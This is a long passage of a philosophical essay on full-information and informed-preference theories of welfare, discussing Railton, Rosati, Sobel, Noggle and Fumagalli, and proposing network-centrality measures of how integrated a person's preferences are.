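Some philosophers try to avoid this slope by refusing to consider hypothetical desires at all. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as denying that a theory of welfare needs idealised desires. Dave already wants companionship, and a cat would give him some, so perhaps the cat is good for him because it satisfies a desire he actually has. Noggle replies that wanting companionship is not the same as wanting a cat. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus may want to see Venus and still be annoyed when a friend wakes her at dawn to see the morning star. To count the cat, we must let Dave's desire be satisfied by anything that amounts to what he wants, and then we must again decide which changes to a person to allow. Opera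 might satisfy a man's desire for good music if he were educated to appreciate it. A man who would like a minor political career could have one by converting to extreme racism and rising through the Ku Klux Klan. If we count only conversions for the better, we again need to know in advance what is better for him.

Railton's adviser offers a more promising way to stop. Railton's definition doesn't require A+ to have lived as an opera lover or a comedian. A+ knows which tastes A could acquire and can imagine what acquiring them would be like, much as an old friend might see that a shy man would love the stage. But A+ still has to judge whether getting over the shyness is worth it, and his judgement depends on his own character. If he is as shy as A, the idea may appal him.

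Noggle thinks people slide towards the ideal observer because they model welfare on knowledge. Ideal conditions for believing are supposed to lead to truth, so people look for ideal conditions for desiring and try to remove every limitation that stands in the way. But truth is the same for everyone, while what makes one person well off may do nothing for another. A scientist can set aside everything peculiar to her own point of view without losing anything, but someone who does this when asking how well her own life is going may set aside what makes it good for her.

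### Why partial information can make things worse

Nobody has full information, so in practice we would have to settle for a better-informed preference and hope that it is closer to the right one. It may not be. Suppose a passenger wants only to arrive as early as possible. The train takes 30 minutes, the bus takes 45, and both are scheduled to leave at nine. She doesn't know that the train will leave 20 minutes late and the bus 10 minutes late. Knowing about neither delay, she prefers the train, which will in fact arrive first, at 9:50 rather than 9:55. If she learns only about the train's delay, she will switch to the bus, because she expects it to arrive at 9:45.

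If she knows nothing about the delays, she takes the train and arrives at 9.50. Suppose someone tells her only about the train's delay. She now expects the train to arrive at 9.50 and the bus at 9.45, so she takes the bus, which arrives at 9.55. If she also knew about the bus's delay, she would take the train. What she was told is true, but it makes her arrive five minutes later than if she had been told nothing.

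Partial information can still be worth having. Suppose she knows that the bus is 10 minutes late one day in five and otherwise on time. If she takes the bus whenever she hears that the train is 20 minutes late, she arrives five minutes sooner on four days out of five and five minutes later on the fifth, an average gain of three minutes. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never lowers it by consulting free evidence before deciding. But the full-information account concerns what she would want if she knew all the facts about today, and information that helps on average can still leave her worse off today.

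Correcting a false belief can backfire in the same way. Suppose Cathy is wrong about her allergy and doesn't know that her landlord evicts tenants who keep pets. If we correct only the first mistake, she gets a cat and loses her flat. So a policymaker who corrects one of a person's errors can't assume that this brings her closer to her fully informed preferences.

### Whether information removes the inconsistency

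Lonnie, Ron and Cathy each had one mistaken or missing preference. The cafeteria diner has two preferences that contradict each other, and information may not help her.

Full information sometimes makes preferences consistent. Suppose a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers C to A only because she thinks C is rarer. Once she learns that A is rarer, she prefers A to C, and her cycle becomes the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C. Similarly, an employee who mistook the pension default for expert advice may, once she learns that it wasn't, choose the same option whatever the default is.

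But suppose the collector compares A with B by colour, B with C by age, and C with A by rarity, and is right about all of these. Learning more about the stamps would give her no reason to change any of her preferences. Like SuperReasoner, the diner may know every relevant fact and still take the pudding only when it is by the till. New information can even make preferences inconsistent. A diner who has never heard that pudding is unhealthy might consistently take it wherever it is placed. Learning this gives her a reason to abstain, but she may act on that reason only when the pudding is not by the till.

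A defender of the account could borrow a reply from Sidgwick. When the pudding is by the till, the diner sees it in front of her, while illness is decades away. Like the man with the champagne, she foresees what will follow without feeling it in advance. If she appreciated every consequence equally vividly wherever the pudding stood, perhaps its position would stop affecting her. This may well be true of some diners, but it depends on a guess that position matters because it changes how vividly they appreciate the consequences. The reply would not apply to someone who takes whatever comes first out of habit, or because she has never settled how much she cares about taste or health.

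The way she pictures the facts can also affect what she wants. Suppose one in ten people who eat as she does will develop diabetes. She could picture the one who falls ill or the nine who stay well. Both pictures are accurate and can be vivid, but they may leave her with different desires. To say what she would want if she appreciated the risk perfectly, we would have to say how much of each picture perfect appreciation includes.

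If information leaves the conflict in place, good reasoning has to resolve it, and versions of the account define good reasoning differently. Railton requires faultless instrumental rationality, which is skill in finding means to one's ends. That skill doesn't determine how much health the diner should give up for how much enjoyment. Railton can say that health and enjoyment are each *a* good for her, but he needs A+ to weigh them to say whether she is better off with the pudding. A+ has the advantage of not standing at the till himself. But Railton asks what A+ would want if he were in the diner's place, and she is sometimes beside the pudding and sometimes across the room. If his advice varies with where she stands, it contains the same contradiction as her preferences.

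Brandt's therapy could leave both of the diner's desires intact. He rejects a desire only if exposure to the facts would weaken it, so a craving that returns whenever pudding is near counts as rational if it is persistent enough. Harsanyi would ask for the diner's considered judgement, as he does with the addict. That works because the addict has already decided that he wants to stop and lacks only the willpower. The diner may reflect just as carefully and still have no view on whether the pudding is worth it.

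Some economists build consistency into the standard from the start. In *The economic uses of utilitarianism*, James Mirrlees accepts that people often fail to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, and proposes judging what is best for them by what they would do if they behaved that way. This guarantees a consistent ranking, because the theory allows no other kind, but it does not determine which one. The diner could become consistent by preferring pudding to nothing in both places, or by preferring nothing to pudding in both.

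Changing as few preferences as possible does not pick out a single ranking. Of the six ways to rank three stamps without ties, three reverse two of the collector's preferences and three reverse only one. Those that reverse only one are A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A, and C ≻ A ≻ B, and each puts a different stamp first. To choose among them, or between the diner's two rankings, "reasoning well" has to include some way of deciding which preference to give up. If the economist decides this from his own view of what matters, he abandons the idea that the person's welfare depends on what she cares about. To keep that idea, he has to find something else in what she wants that favours one preference over the other.

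## Whether a fully informed self can speak for the actual person

People trust informed preferences because of simple cases. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire vanishes, which is clearly an improvement, and the person is otherwise much the same. The full-information account extends this reasoning to what someone would want if she knew everything relevant to her life. Some critics think that nobody could know all this in the required way and still have preferences. Others accept that such a self could exist but argue that it would be a stranger to her, and that its wishes would therefore have no bearing on her welfare.

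### Lives that only some people can appreciate

Rosati (1995) calls the fully informed self the Ideal Advisor. Her article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as religious or secular, or in the arts or in business. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts these choices with choosing an ice cream. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle.

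Norlin's summary suggests the following argument:

1. What is good for a person is what her Ideal Advisor, who fully comprehends both lives, would want for her.
2. To comprehend a life fully, the Advisor must appreciate it imaginatively as well as know the facts about it.
3. Only someone with the right traits can appreciate each life, and the traits that one life requires may exclude those that the other requires.
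4. The Advisor must therefore be able to take on either set of traits.
5. A preference between the two lives has to come from a settled personality, and anyone so changeable has none.
6. So the Advisor has no preference between the lives, and the account does not determine which would be better.

The third premise is easiest to accept when the facts include feelings. The Advisor has to empathise with people to grasp how much it hurts them when a friend freely points out their faults. It is less clear that the Advisor has to be obtuse to understand obtuseness. Novelists write convincingly about people unlike themselves, and a reformed drinker can remember what drinking was like. Gerald Beaulieu argued in a 1997 thesis that a good enough memory would let someone appreciate different points of view. Rosati could reply that people's memories change as they do. A woman who has become sympathetic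 may remember her obtuse years with embarrassment, although she felt comfortable at the time.

We could avoid the fifth premise by giving the Advisor the actual person's character. The Advisor would then have a standpoint from which to prefer one life, but might be unable to appreciate the other fully. Defenders of the account must therefore give up either full appreciation or a settled character. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an Ideal Advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. That is true, but the account defines welfare by what the Advisor prefers, so its defenders need a reason to think that the Advisor would prefer anything.

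### Remembering every life at once

David Sobel reached a similar conclusion in 1994 by asking how the informed self would acquire its knowledge. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a contributor called crazy88 and a co-author summarise his objections, and the writer Gwern outlines them in *Against utilitarianism*. His central argument goes roughly like this:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, her informed self must know what it would be like for her to live each of them.
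2. For some lives, only someone who has lived them can know this.
3. Living one life can leave someone unable to experience another without bias.
4. If the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives distort the later ones.
5. If the informed self forgets each life before starting the next, it can experience each one properly, but it can't compare them until its memories return.
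6. Once they return, it judges every life from a perspective very different from the one it had while living that life, so it may misjudge them.
7. Neither procedure therefore yields a ranking we can rely on.

Suppose the informed self is comparing the lives of a famous pianist and a shepherd. If it remembers being famous, it might find the shepherd's life dull or a relief, though a shepherd who had never left the valley would feel neither. If it lives as a shepherd without those memories, it learns what that life is like for him. But when the memories return, it has to judge the shepherd's contentment from a perspective he never had.

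Sobel adds that the process might drive the informed self mad. A defender can stipulate that it stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author suggest that anyone who could stay sane might be too unlike the actual person to set the standard for her good. Loeb, who on Gwern's account largely agrees with Sobel, worries that learning enough would take lifetimes. Gwern replies that physics allows psychologies other than the human one, so some being could learn that much. Even if one could, the account also needs that being to be a version of the actual person.

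A further objection concerns time. People's outlooks change as they get older, so a person has a different informed self at 20 and at 60, and the two may disagree. Crazy88 and the co-author propose a kind of parliament, in which many informed versions of a person, developed from different starting points, vote and make trades. But voting can bring back the inconsistency. Suppose three versions of a woman rank the lives of an artist, a banker and a carer:

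- First version: artist ≻ banker ≻ carer.
- Second version: banker ≻ carer ≻ artist.
- Third version: carer ≻ artist ≻ banker.

Two of her three versions prefer being an artist to being a banker, two prefer being a banker to being a carer, and two prefer being a carer to being an artist. Majority voting therefore gives her cyclic preferences, like the stamp collector's, even though each version's preferences are consistent. Trading might break the cycle, but the outcome could depend on the rules of trade. The proposal also aims to estimate what a person values, not to define it. Its proponents concede that no member of the parliament has the experience to compare her own life with all the others, and that this might be fatal to a definition.

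Gwern thinks Sobel's argument depends on assuming that the judge of lives must never make mistakes. People constantly make rough comparisons between lives, so perhaps a rough judge is good enough. This reply works if there is already a fact about which life is better and the judge is trying to discover it. But if a life is better for someone because her informed self prefers it, there is no independent fact for the informed self to get wrong.

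A better reply accepts that some lives can't be ranked against each other. One of Gwern's readers suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, neither life is better for her and the two are incomparable. We don't expect a definition of baldness to classify every head, and we might not expect a theory of welfare to rank the pianist's life against the shepherd's. Gaps in the ranking would matter to someone deciding whether to enter a convent, but much less to a cafeteria director, because the diner knows what it's like to eat a pudding and to go without, and doesn't have to become a different person to do either.

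### The same facts in different words

David Velleman's 1988 criticism of Brandt applies even to the diner. Velleman pointed out that different vivid presentations of the same facts may move people differently, as the two pictures of her diabetes risk may move her. Showing her both doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to decide how long she spends on each and which she sees last. We also can't choose the presentation that moves her as much as the facts deserve, because we were trying to find out how much they deserve to move her.

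A defender of the full-information account could count only the preferences a person would have under every accurate presentation of the facts. This would work well for Loeb's would-be spectator, who presumably loses his desire to see the attorney hanged however he learns the truth. But the account would then resemble Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which ranks one option above another only when no frame reverses the choice. If the diner would refuse pudding after picturing the one person who falls ill but still want it after picturing the nine who stay well, the account would rank neither eating the pudding nor skipping it above the other.

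### Why a stranger's wishes might not matter

Even if we could solve all these problems, another would remain. Noggle imagines events that turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. He would be the same physical being in either case, but the neo-Nazi would hate what Noggle now cares about. If Noggle learned that he would become a neo-Nazi, he would be distressed and disgusted by his future self. The ideal observer must still consult both the monk and the neo-Nazi about Noggle's welfare.

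Noggle separates the metaphysical question of whether a person survives a change from the psychological question of whether he could still recognise his own concerns in the result. He does not claim that the neo-Nazi would literally be somebody else. The economist Tyler Cowen made a stronger claim in 1993, calling a self with a radically different brain "a different individual altogether". Noggle's weaker, psychological claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require a theory of when one person ends and another begins.

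The philosopher Mark Johnston argues more bluntly that someone who hears that her ideal self would value things differently can answer "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value. Rosati likewise argues that a person may not care about what her Advisor cares about. Norlin compares such a person to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would love it.

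However, people can say "So what?" to good advice too. Lonnie might say it when he hears that his informed self would drink water, and water would still be better for him. We can answer Lonnie by telling him that he is dehydrated and that water will make him feel better, which he already wants. But if Noggle asks why he should care about success in a racist movement, we can tell him only that he would care about it after a conversion that he dreads. Johnston's reply is therefore strongest when a person understands what her informed self wants, and why, and still finds nothing in it that connects with her own concerns.

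Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a related difficulty in Railton's version, in which the informed self gives advice. The adviser can't reasonably want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Whether the desire would be irrational depends on how she could come to have it, and therefore on what the adviser could reliably tell her. Lonnie's adviser can explain dehydration in a sentence, but an opera lover would find it much harder to convey the pleasures of opera to someone who has never heard any.

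Grüne-Yanoff raises the issue with a concert hall built at public expense, which the taxpayers would want only if they had received a musical education. Suppose the hall costs one of them $60 a year in tax. Without the education, she never goes and loses the $60. With it, she would value the concerts at $100 a year, for a net gain of $40. Once the hall is open, lessons costing $200 would pay for themselves in two years, because they make her $100 a year better off.

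Railton's adviser would at least distinguish these two cases. He asks what she should seek in her actual circumstances, so if she is never going to have the lessons, he would tell her to oppose the hall. Now suppose the lessons are available and would also change how she feels about dancing. She currently spends her Saturdays at a dance club, and losing them would be as bad for her as losing $150 a year. After the lessons, she would find the club silly and stop going without regret. Leaving aside the price of the lessons, the hall and the lessons together would make her $40 a year better off by her later values but $210 a year worse off by her present ones, because she would pay the tax and lose the club for concerts she doesn't presently value. The adviser can't say which figure measures her welfare without first deciding whether to use her present or later values.

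Sobel's last objection is that an adviser who has experienced perfection may think an ordinary life is not worth living. Someone with a severe brain injury might similarly despair of her life because she compares it with her life before the injury. Railton could ask the adviser to ignore the comparison, but he concedes that an informed self may be unable to set its own situation aside.

### How strong the internalist intuition has to be

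The internalist intuition, as stated, does not support the critics. It requires only the capacity to care, and a taxpayer who would love concerts after some lessons seems to have that capacity. Her informed self's enthusiasm is evidence of this if she could actually become like that self. A tone-deaf man might enjoy twelve-tone music if he had perfect pitch, but that is little evidence that he has the capacity to care about it. Most taxpayers, however, could easily get a musical education. Noggle finds the prospect of converting to neo-Nazism disturbing because that change may be within his reach too.

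A critic therefore needs a stronger premise to argue that the informed self is a stranger. The table compares three candidates with the original intuition, which is in the last row. Each states a necessary condition for something to be good for a person, so something that meets the condition may still be bad for them.

| Something can be good for a person only if… | A cat for Dave, the loner who has never thought of getting one | Opera for someone who would need lessons | Success as a neo-Nazi for Noggle |
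|---|---|---|---|
| she already wants it | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| she would care about it when calm and aware of the available facts | allowed | often ruled out | ruled out |
| she could come to care about it and keep her deepest concerns | allowed | usually allowed | ruled out |
| she could come to care about it somehow | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The first premise is too strong. It implies that nobody can benefit from something that has never occurred to her, which would make it impossible to give someone a good surprise. Noggle points out that the best presents are often things that people didn't know they would like. Jane has no wish to go skiing but would love it if she tried, so a ski trip might be an excellent present for her.

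The second premise comes from Rosati. She appeals to what Norlin describes as ordinary optimal conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. These conditions require no superhuman abilities, so anyone can hope to meet them. But they may rule out some things that are good for a person. Many people have to try something before they care about it, and it seems that opera could be good for someone even if a description of it doesn't interest her.

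The third premise fits all three cases best. It explains why Noggle can dismiss the neo-Nazi's wishes but not those of a version of himself who had learned to ski. It also fits the idea behind preferentialism, that a person's life should be judged by standards she can recognise as her own. For the taxpayer, the verdict depends on the role dancing plays in her life. If it's just a way to fill a Saturday, she can give it up for concerts and remain much the same person. If she met her husband at the club and has built her friendships around it, her later indifference to dancing is closer to a conversion.

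The obvious counterexample is a conversion that seems to benefit the convert. At the start of Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge cares about money and despises company. By the end he has given up the concern he had organised his life around, and most readers think he is much better off. A critic could reply that old Scrooge had a buried longing for company, which the ghosts brought back by showing him his lonely childhood. This reading is plausible, but it won't fit every conversion. Noggle would say that where no such longing exists, the new life may be more admirable without being better for the person who had the old concerns. Readers who think that even a miser without this longing would gain from the change have to reject the third premise.

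Rosati argues that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motivations, and so can't deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motivations. If a man with little empathy wishes he were kinder, his more empathetic informed self is not a complete stranger, because he already wants to become more like that self. This reply doesn't help with a man who is content to be callous.

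Some philosophers reject the intuition even in its weakest form. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gave for thinking that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her, and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, critics of the informed self can't take even the weak premise for granted, and they need separate arguments for the stronger ones. But this result would also be a problem for preferentialists, because the intuition is one of the main reasons to accept their view.

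So the most defensible premise is strong evidence against the ideal observer but hardly affects the simple correction of factual errors. Lonnie can learn that he is dehydrated without changing what he cares about most, and none of his informed self's advice has to seem foreign to him.

### Why someone who starts from desires would correct them

If a person's welfare depends on what she wants, it may seem odd to correct her wants. David Enoch made this point in 2005 with the example of a watch. We check a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, improving the conditions under which people form desires makes sense if their desires are meant to track an independent truth about what is good for them. But a preferentialist thinks there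 is no such truth, because preferences are what make things good for people.

Railton may have an answer, because on his view the adviser's preference for water only indicates that water is good for Lonnie, so there is something for the preference to track. Someone who holds that satisfying the informed preference is what makes Lonnie better off can't give this answer.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, argues that subjectivists, who base a person's good on her attitudes, can justify correcting those attitudes in subjectivist terms. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be doomed. One justification would be that she wants the marriage she imagines, which she cannot have. To find out how she feels about the marriage she would actually get, we have to tell her what it would be like. This correction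 requires no standard of a good marriage apart from her own attitudes.

This justification also suggests a limit on how far to correct someone's preferences. It gives a subjectivist reason to correct the woman's picture of what she is choosing by telling her the truth about her sweetheart, but no similar reason to make her patient enough to put up with him, because that would change her character. The line is harder to draw with acquired tastes, because musical training both teaches people what is in the music and changes how they respond to it.

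Enoch rejected Sobel's argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked that correcting attitudes can serve very different purposes. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism requires correcting attitudes in some way, but not in the way most subjectivists propose. The diner's case shows why the purpose matters, because full information may ensure that she responds to the real pudding but still leave her preferences in conflict.

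The essay *On the limits of idealized values* leans towards another view, that informed selves have only as much authority as people give them. It accepts that someone who already values a thing can make mistakes about how to get it, but otherwise holds that we can choose how far to defer to hypothetical versions of ourselves. This is sensible advice for someone deciding how to live. It is less useful for measuring welfare, because most people have never considered whether to defer to a musically educated version of themselves, and economists have to measure their welfare without waiting for them to decide.

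### Asking for less than full information

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. If we required only what she is capable of knowing, Rosati might have no objection. But a limit on information can exclude facts that matter. Loeb objects, according to Gwern, that if only the science of a person's own day counted, her good would depend on when she lived. The smoker of 1900 didn't know that smoking damages the lungs, and learning this wouldn't have made him a different person. So it seems better to limit how much we change a person's character than to limit which facts she may learn.

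Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also defends a less demanding standard. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Informed preferences may rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent. How much a person needs to know can vary with the person and the choice, so someone buying a house might need to know more than someone buying lunch.

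The critics Fumagalli answers pose a dilemma. If informed preferences are supposed to exist already, they seem to require the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues objected to. If they are hypothetical, they may be too remote from people to measure their welfare. Fumagalli gives a good but limited reply to the first point. He says his conditions concern how well informed and how consistent a preference is, not the mental process that produced it. An economist can check whether someone's ranking is transitive and based on accurate information without supposing that an inner rational agent produced it.

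Fumagalli replies to the second point that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better than those who satisfy ill-informed or inconsistent ones. For example, someone with cyclic preferences can end up with a guaranteed loss of money, as the stamp collector did. But to say that people do better, we need a measure of how well they are doing. If that measure is independent of their informed preferences, then those preferences are reliable in the way a good watch is, and Enoch's question arises again. If the measure is how far people satisfy their informed preferences, the claim is true by definition. Fumagalli's reply is more convincing where people have a clear goal, such as a comfortable retirement, and better information helps them reach it.

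The modest standard brings the informed self much closer to someone the actual person could become by reading a leaflet and thinking carefully. But it has much less of the power to resolve conflicts that made full information attractive. Fumagalli cites Bernheim and Rangel's approach to show that economists can identify informed preferences without positing an inner agent. But if the diner has read and understood the leaflet and still eats pudding only when it is by the till, that approach leaves her two options unranked.

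## What makes one preference more integrated than another

On the integrity account, we choose between the diner's two preferences about pudding by looking at how each connects with the rest of what she wants. Perhaps going without fits with her running, her diet and her hope of seeing her grandchildren grow up, while eating the pudding has little to do with anything else she cares about. To apply the account, we therefore need a way to measure these connections. The idea behind the account goes back to Bernard Williams's work on what makes a life a person's own.

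### From ground projects to a web of preferences

Williams thought that a few commitments, which he called ground projects, give a person's life its character and give him a reason to go on living. Adrian Piper explains in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that a ground project need not be selfish. It may be altruistic, or it may consist in involvement with one other person. Williams objected that utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to do whatever makes people best off overall, requires a person to abandon his own deepest project whenever other people's interests add up to more.

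Ground projects are too rare to settle most conflicts between preferences. Few people's reasons for living depend on what they eat for lunch or how much they pay into a pension. To compare two ordinary preferences, we need degrees of integration, and Williams's readers found a model for these in the theory of knowledge.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine pictured everything we believe as a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience contradicts us, we have to revise something, but we have a lot of choice about what. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will normally give up her belief that there are some and leave physics alone, because people tend to change the system as little as they can. She could also keep the belief and decide she is hallucinating. No belief is immune to revision, not even the laws of logic.

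Quine called a statement central if it has little special connection with any particular experience, and peripheral if people are relatively likely to revise it when a particular experience goes against them. He did not define the centre by counting links. His definition would not help with preferences, because a central preference would be one that the diner is unlikely to give up, and a craving would count as central just for being stubborn. Advising her to give up the less central preference would only be telling her to give up the one she was going to give up anyway.

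Noggle extends the web to desires and gives its centre a different meaning. A few core desires, usually very general ones, support layers of more particular desires. For example, if a woman wants to be a loyal friend and learns that her friend is lonely, she comes to want to phone him this evening. Some core desires, such as those for food, love and self-esteem, are probably built into everyone. Others, like a commitment to honesty or to raising a family, vary from person to person. Whims and passing moods lie at the edge. Core desires mostly influence the outer ones rather than the reverse, so the woman can lose her wish to phone tonight and still want just as much to be a loyal friend.

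Noggle mentions two signs of a core desire. The person has built many of her other desires around it, and she can't imagine losing it without imagining herself as somebody else. He also says that the desire is central partly because it matters so much to her. These signs usually go together, but they don't have to.

Grüne-Yanoff applies the web to preferences. A commitment belongs to the core because of its links to the person's other preferences, and neither the person nor an observer can put it there by declaring it important. This change answers an objection to Williams in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, that people may identify with a commitment out of ignorance or self-deception. A man may sincerely think of himself as a novelist although he has never arranged a day around writing, while his liking for company, which he never mentions, has determined his job, his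 flat and how he spends his evenings. Judged by these links, his core includes company but not writing.

An observer still has to decide what counts as a link between preferences. If similar content is enough, she could link the man's fondness for oranges to a concern for his health, even if he has never thought about his health. A safer test is whether losing one preference would weaken the other. The answer depends on him rather than on how she classifies his preferences, though it may be hard for her to discover.

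### Endorsement and the whole self

Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test of which desires are a person's own, based on second-order desires. A student who wants to go to a party may wish that he wanted to study. According to Frankfurt, the desire to study is then more his own than the desire to go to the party. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for someone who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is.

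The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the conflict can reappear at a higher level. The student ranks success above fun, but he also fears that a ruthless pursuit of success would make him boring. He could look for a third-order desire to settle the matter, and then a fourth. Frankfurt thought that a wholehearted decision ends this search, because the student makes a desire fully his own by deciding to stand behind it. This may be a good account of how people settle their conflicts, but an economist can't use it if the diner has never made such a decision about pudding.

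Noggle ranks core desires above higher-order ones because he thinks that higher-order desires normally get their content from the core. The student disapproves of his wish to party because he cares about success, and that concern also supports much else that he wants. If higher-order desires tend to be a good guide to what is really a person's own, this is because they tend to express something more central than the desires they are about. On this view, we should follow the core when the two conflict. Suppose a woman has organised her friendships, working hours and savings around painting, but wishes she did not care about it because she had a strict upbringing. If the wish has little connection with the rest of her life, painting has the better claim to be part of who she is.

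Frankfurt's test seems to do better with addiction. A man's heroin habit may determine where he lives, whom he sees and how he spends his money, while his wish to stop is three weeks old. A count of links could put the heroin at the centre of his life. Noggle offers a partial reply. He holds that desires which are not truly a person's own arise from states cut off from his ordinary beliefs, and are therefore as peripheral as a desire can be. The craving does seem to be cut off, since it persists whatever the man learns about heroin. But it is cut off only from what might change it, and it still controls much of what he does. The better reply is that his wish to stop may be new but is probably not isolated. It may draw on his love for his children, his fear of dying and his shame at stealing, all of which are older than the habit.

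Critics of Frankfurt also object that a car dealer who lies to every customer could be wholehearted, although nobody would say he has integrity. This is a fair objection to an account of integrity as a virtue, but a much weaker one to a measure of welfare, because bad people can presumably do well by their own standards. Noggle accepts that an evil person may flourish by satisfying evil desires.

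Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, reject the idea that only a person's reflective judgements represent her. Their evidence is inverse akrasia, in which someone does the right thing against his own moral convictions. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over the runaway slave Jim but finds he can't. Readers still give him credit. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, he deserves praise to the degree that the motives behind his action are integrated with his whole personality, meaning that they are deep and do not conflict with other deep beliefs and desires.

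A firefighter whose courage runs through everything she does may deserve great praise for the rescue that kills her, but it does not follow that she was better off for going in. Still, requiring that deep states not conflict would be a sensible addition to a count of links. Suppose a man's caution supports five of his preferences but conflicts with three other things he cares about, while his taste for adventure supports four preferences and conflicts with nothing. If we subtracted the conflicts, adventure would come out ahead by four to two.

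### Two measures of centrality

To define centrality exactly, number a person's preferences from 1 to n. Let aᵢⱼ equal 1 if a relation of support links preference i with preference j, and 0 if none does. The simplest measure is the number of links that a preference has:

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

This measure treats all links alike. But Grüne-Yanoff remarks that links to identity-conferring preferences matter too, so one link to the thing a woman lives for might count for more than two links to trifles. We can allow for this by making each preference's score proportional to the total score of the preferences it is linked with:

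cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ

This is called eigenvector centrality. If the web is all in one piece, only one value of λ lets the equations hold with every score above zero, and that value fixes the scores relative to one another. The calculation starts by giving every preference a score of one. Each round adds the neighbours' scores to each preference's own score, then scales all the results down by the same factor. The rounds continue until the proportions stop changing.

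Suppose a woman's life centres on bringing up her daughter. This commitment supports her preferences for free weekends, a flat near the school, a steady job and early nights, none of which is linked to anything else. It also supports her preference for owning a car, which is linked to her liking for long drives, which is in turn linked to her liking for radio plays. The table gives both measures, with the recursive scores set so that bringing up her daughter scores 1.

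| Preference | Number of links | Recursive score |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing up her daughter | 5 | 1.00 |
| Owning a car | 2 | 0.57 |
| Free weekends (likewise the flat, the job and early nights) | 1 | 0.43 |
| Long drives | 2 | 0.30 |
| Radio plays | 1 | 0.13 |

Long drives have more links than free weekends, but free weekends have the higher recursive score because their one link is with her daughter. If the two preferences conflicted, the recursive measure would favor free weekends, which seems right.

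Both measures assume that we can rank preferences in a single order of centrality. Noggle doubts this, because he thinks that people almost certainly have more than one core and that comparisons of centrality may not be perfectly transitive. A woman's work might be more central than her politics, and her politics more central than her religion, without her work being more central than her religion. No set of scores could represent these comparisons, for the same reason that no welfare numbers could represent the stamp collector's cycle.

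Money raises a different problem. Nearly everything people want costs money, so a preference for money would link to preferences all over the web, and either measure would make it central for almost everyone. To avoid this, we have to record which preference supports which. The woman wants money because she wants the flat near the school, not the other way round. If we count only the preferences that a given preference supports, money correctly moves to the edge of the web for most people.

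But a highly particular preference, such as the preference to wear a helmet today, scores zero because it supports nothing. One solution is to let it inherit the score of the general preference behind it. Philosophers call the general preference a type and its particular instances tokens.

### The cyclist and her helmet

Suppose a cyclist prefers to wear her helmet when she passes a road-safety poster on her way out, but prefers to leave it at home when she passes a mirror. Her preference for the helmet falls under a general preference for caution, which also supports five other preferences: wearing a seat belt, keeping a smoke alarm, putting on sunscreen, locking the door at night and having medical check-ups. Her preference for going without it falls under a liking for fashion, which supports only two others, concerning her clothes and her haircut, so her preference for the helmet is more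 integrated.

This result seems sensible, and nobody had to declare that safety matters more than looks. But any such count should give the same result when we describe the same preferences in different words, a test that comes from neither Noggle nor Grüne-Yanoff. Suppose we replace "clothes" with coats, shoes, shirts, trousers, scarves and gloves. Fashion now supports these six preferences and the one about her haircut, which makes seven. Going bareheaded now wins by seven to five, even though the cyclist's preferences haven't changed.

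The recursive measure is even more sensitive to this change. If nothing links caution with fashion, the web is in two pieces. The equations can then hold with the largest λ only if every preference in the less connected piece scores zero. Caution supports six preferences, including wearing the helmet, and fashion supports three, including going bareheaded, so everything to do with fashion scores zero. After we split up the clothes, fashion supports eight, and everything to do with caution scores zero instead.

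A defender could count only types, not tokens. That would block the trick, but caution and fashion would then have one point each, so the count would not decide between them.

It would be better to have a rule for when two preferences are distinct. We might count them separately only if the cyclist could learn something that made her drop one and keep the other. This rule stops us from splitting her preference about seat belts into one for Mondays and one for Tuesdays, because nothing she is likely to learn would affect only the Mondays. But she could learn that fashionable shoes were ruining her feet and still care about coats, so her preferences about the six kinds of clothing count as six. The rule must also apply to caution. If her check-ups are with a dentist, an optician and a nurse who takes her blood pressure, they would count as three preferences, which would bring caution up to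 seven and produce a tie.

The rule makes the count depend on facts about her, but they may be the wrong facts. Shops sell many more kinds of clothing than of smoke alarm, and it would be odd if her welfare depended on that. People who know a lot about a subject also draw finer distinctions within it, so a wine merchant may have forty separate preferences about wine and only one about his marriage.

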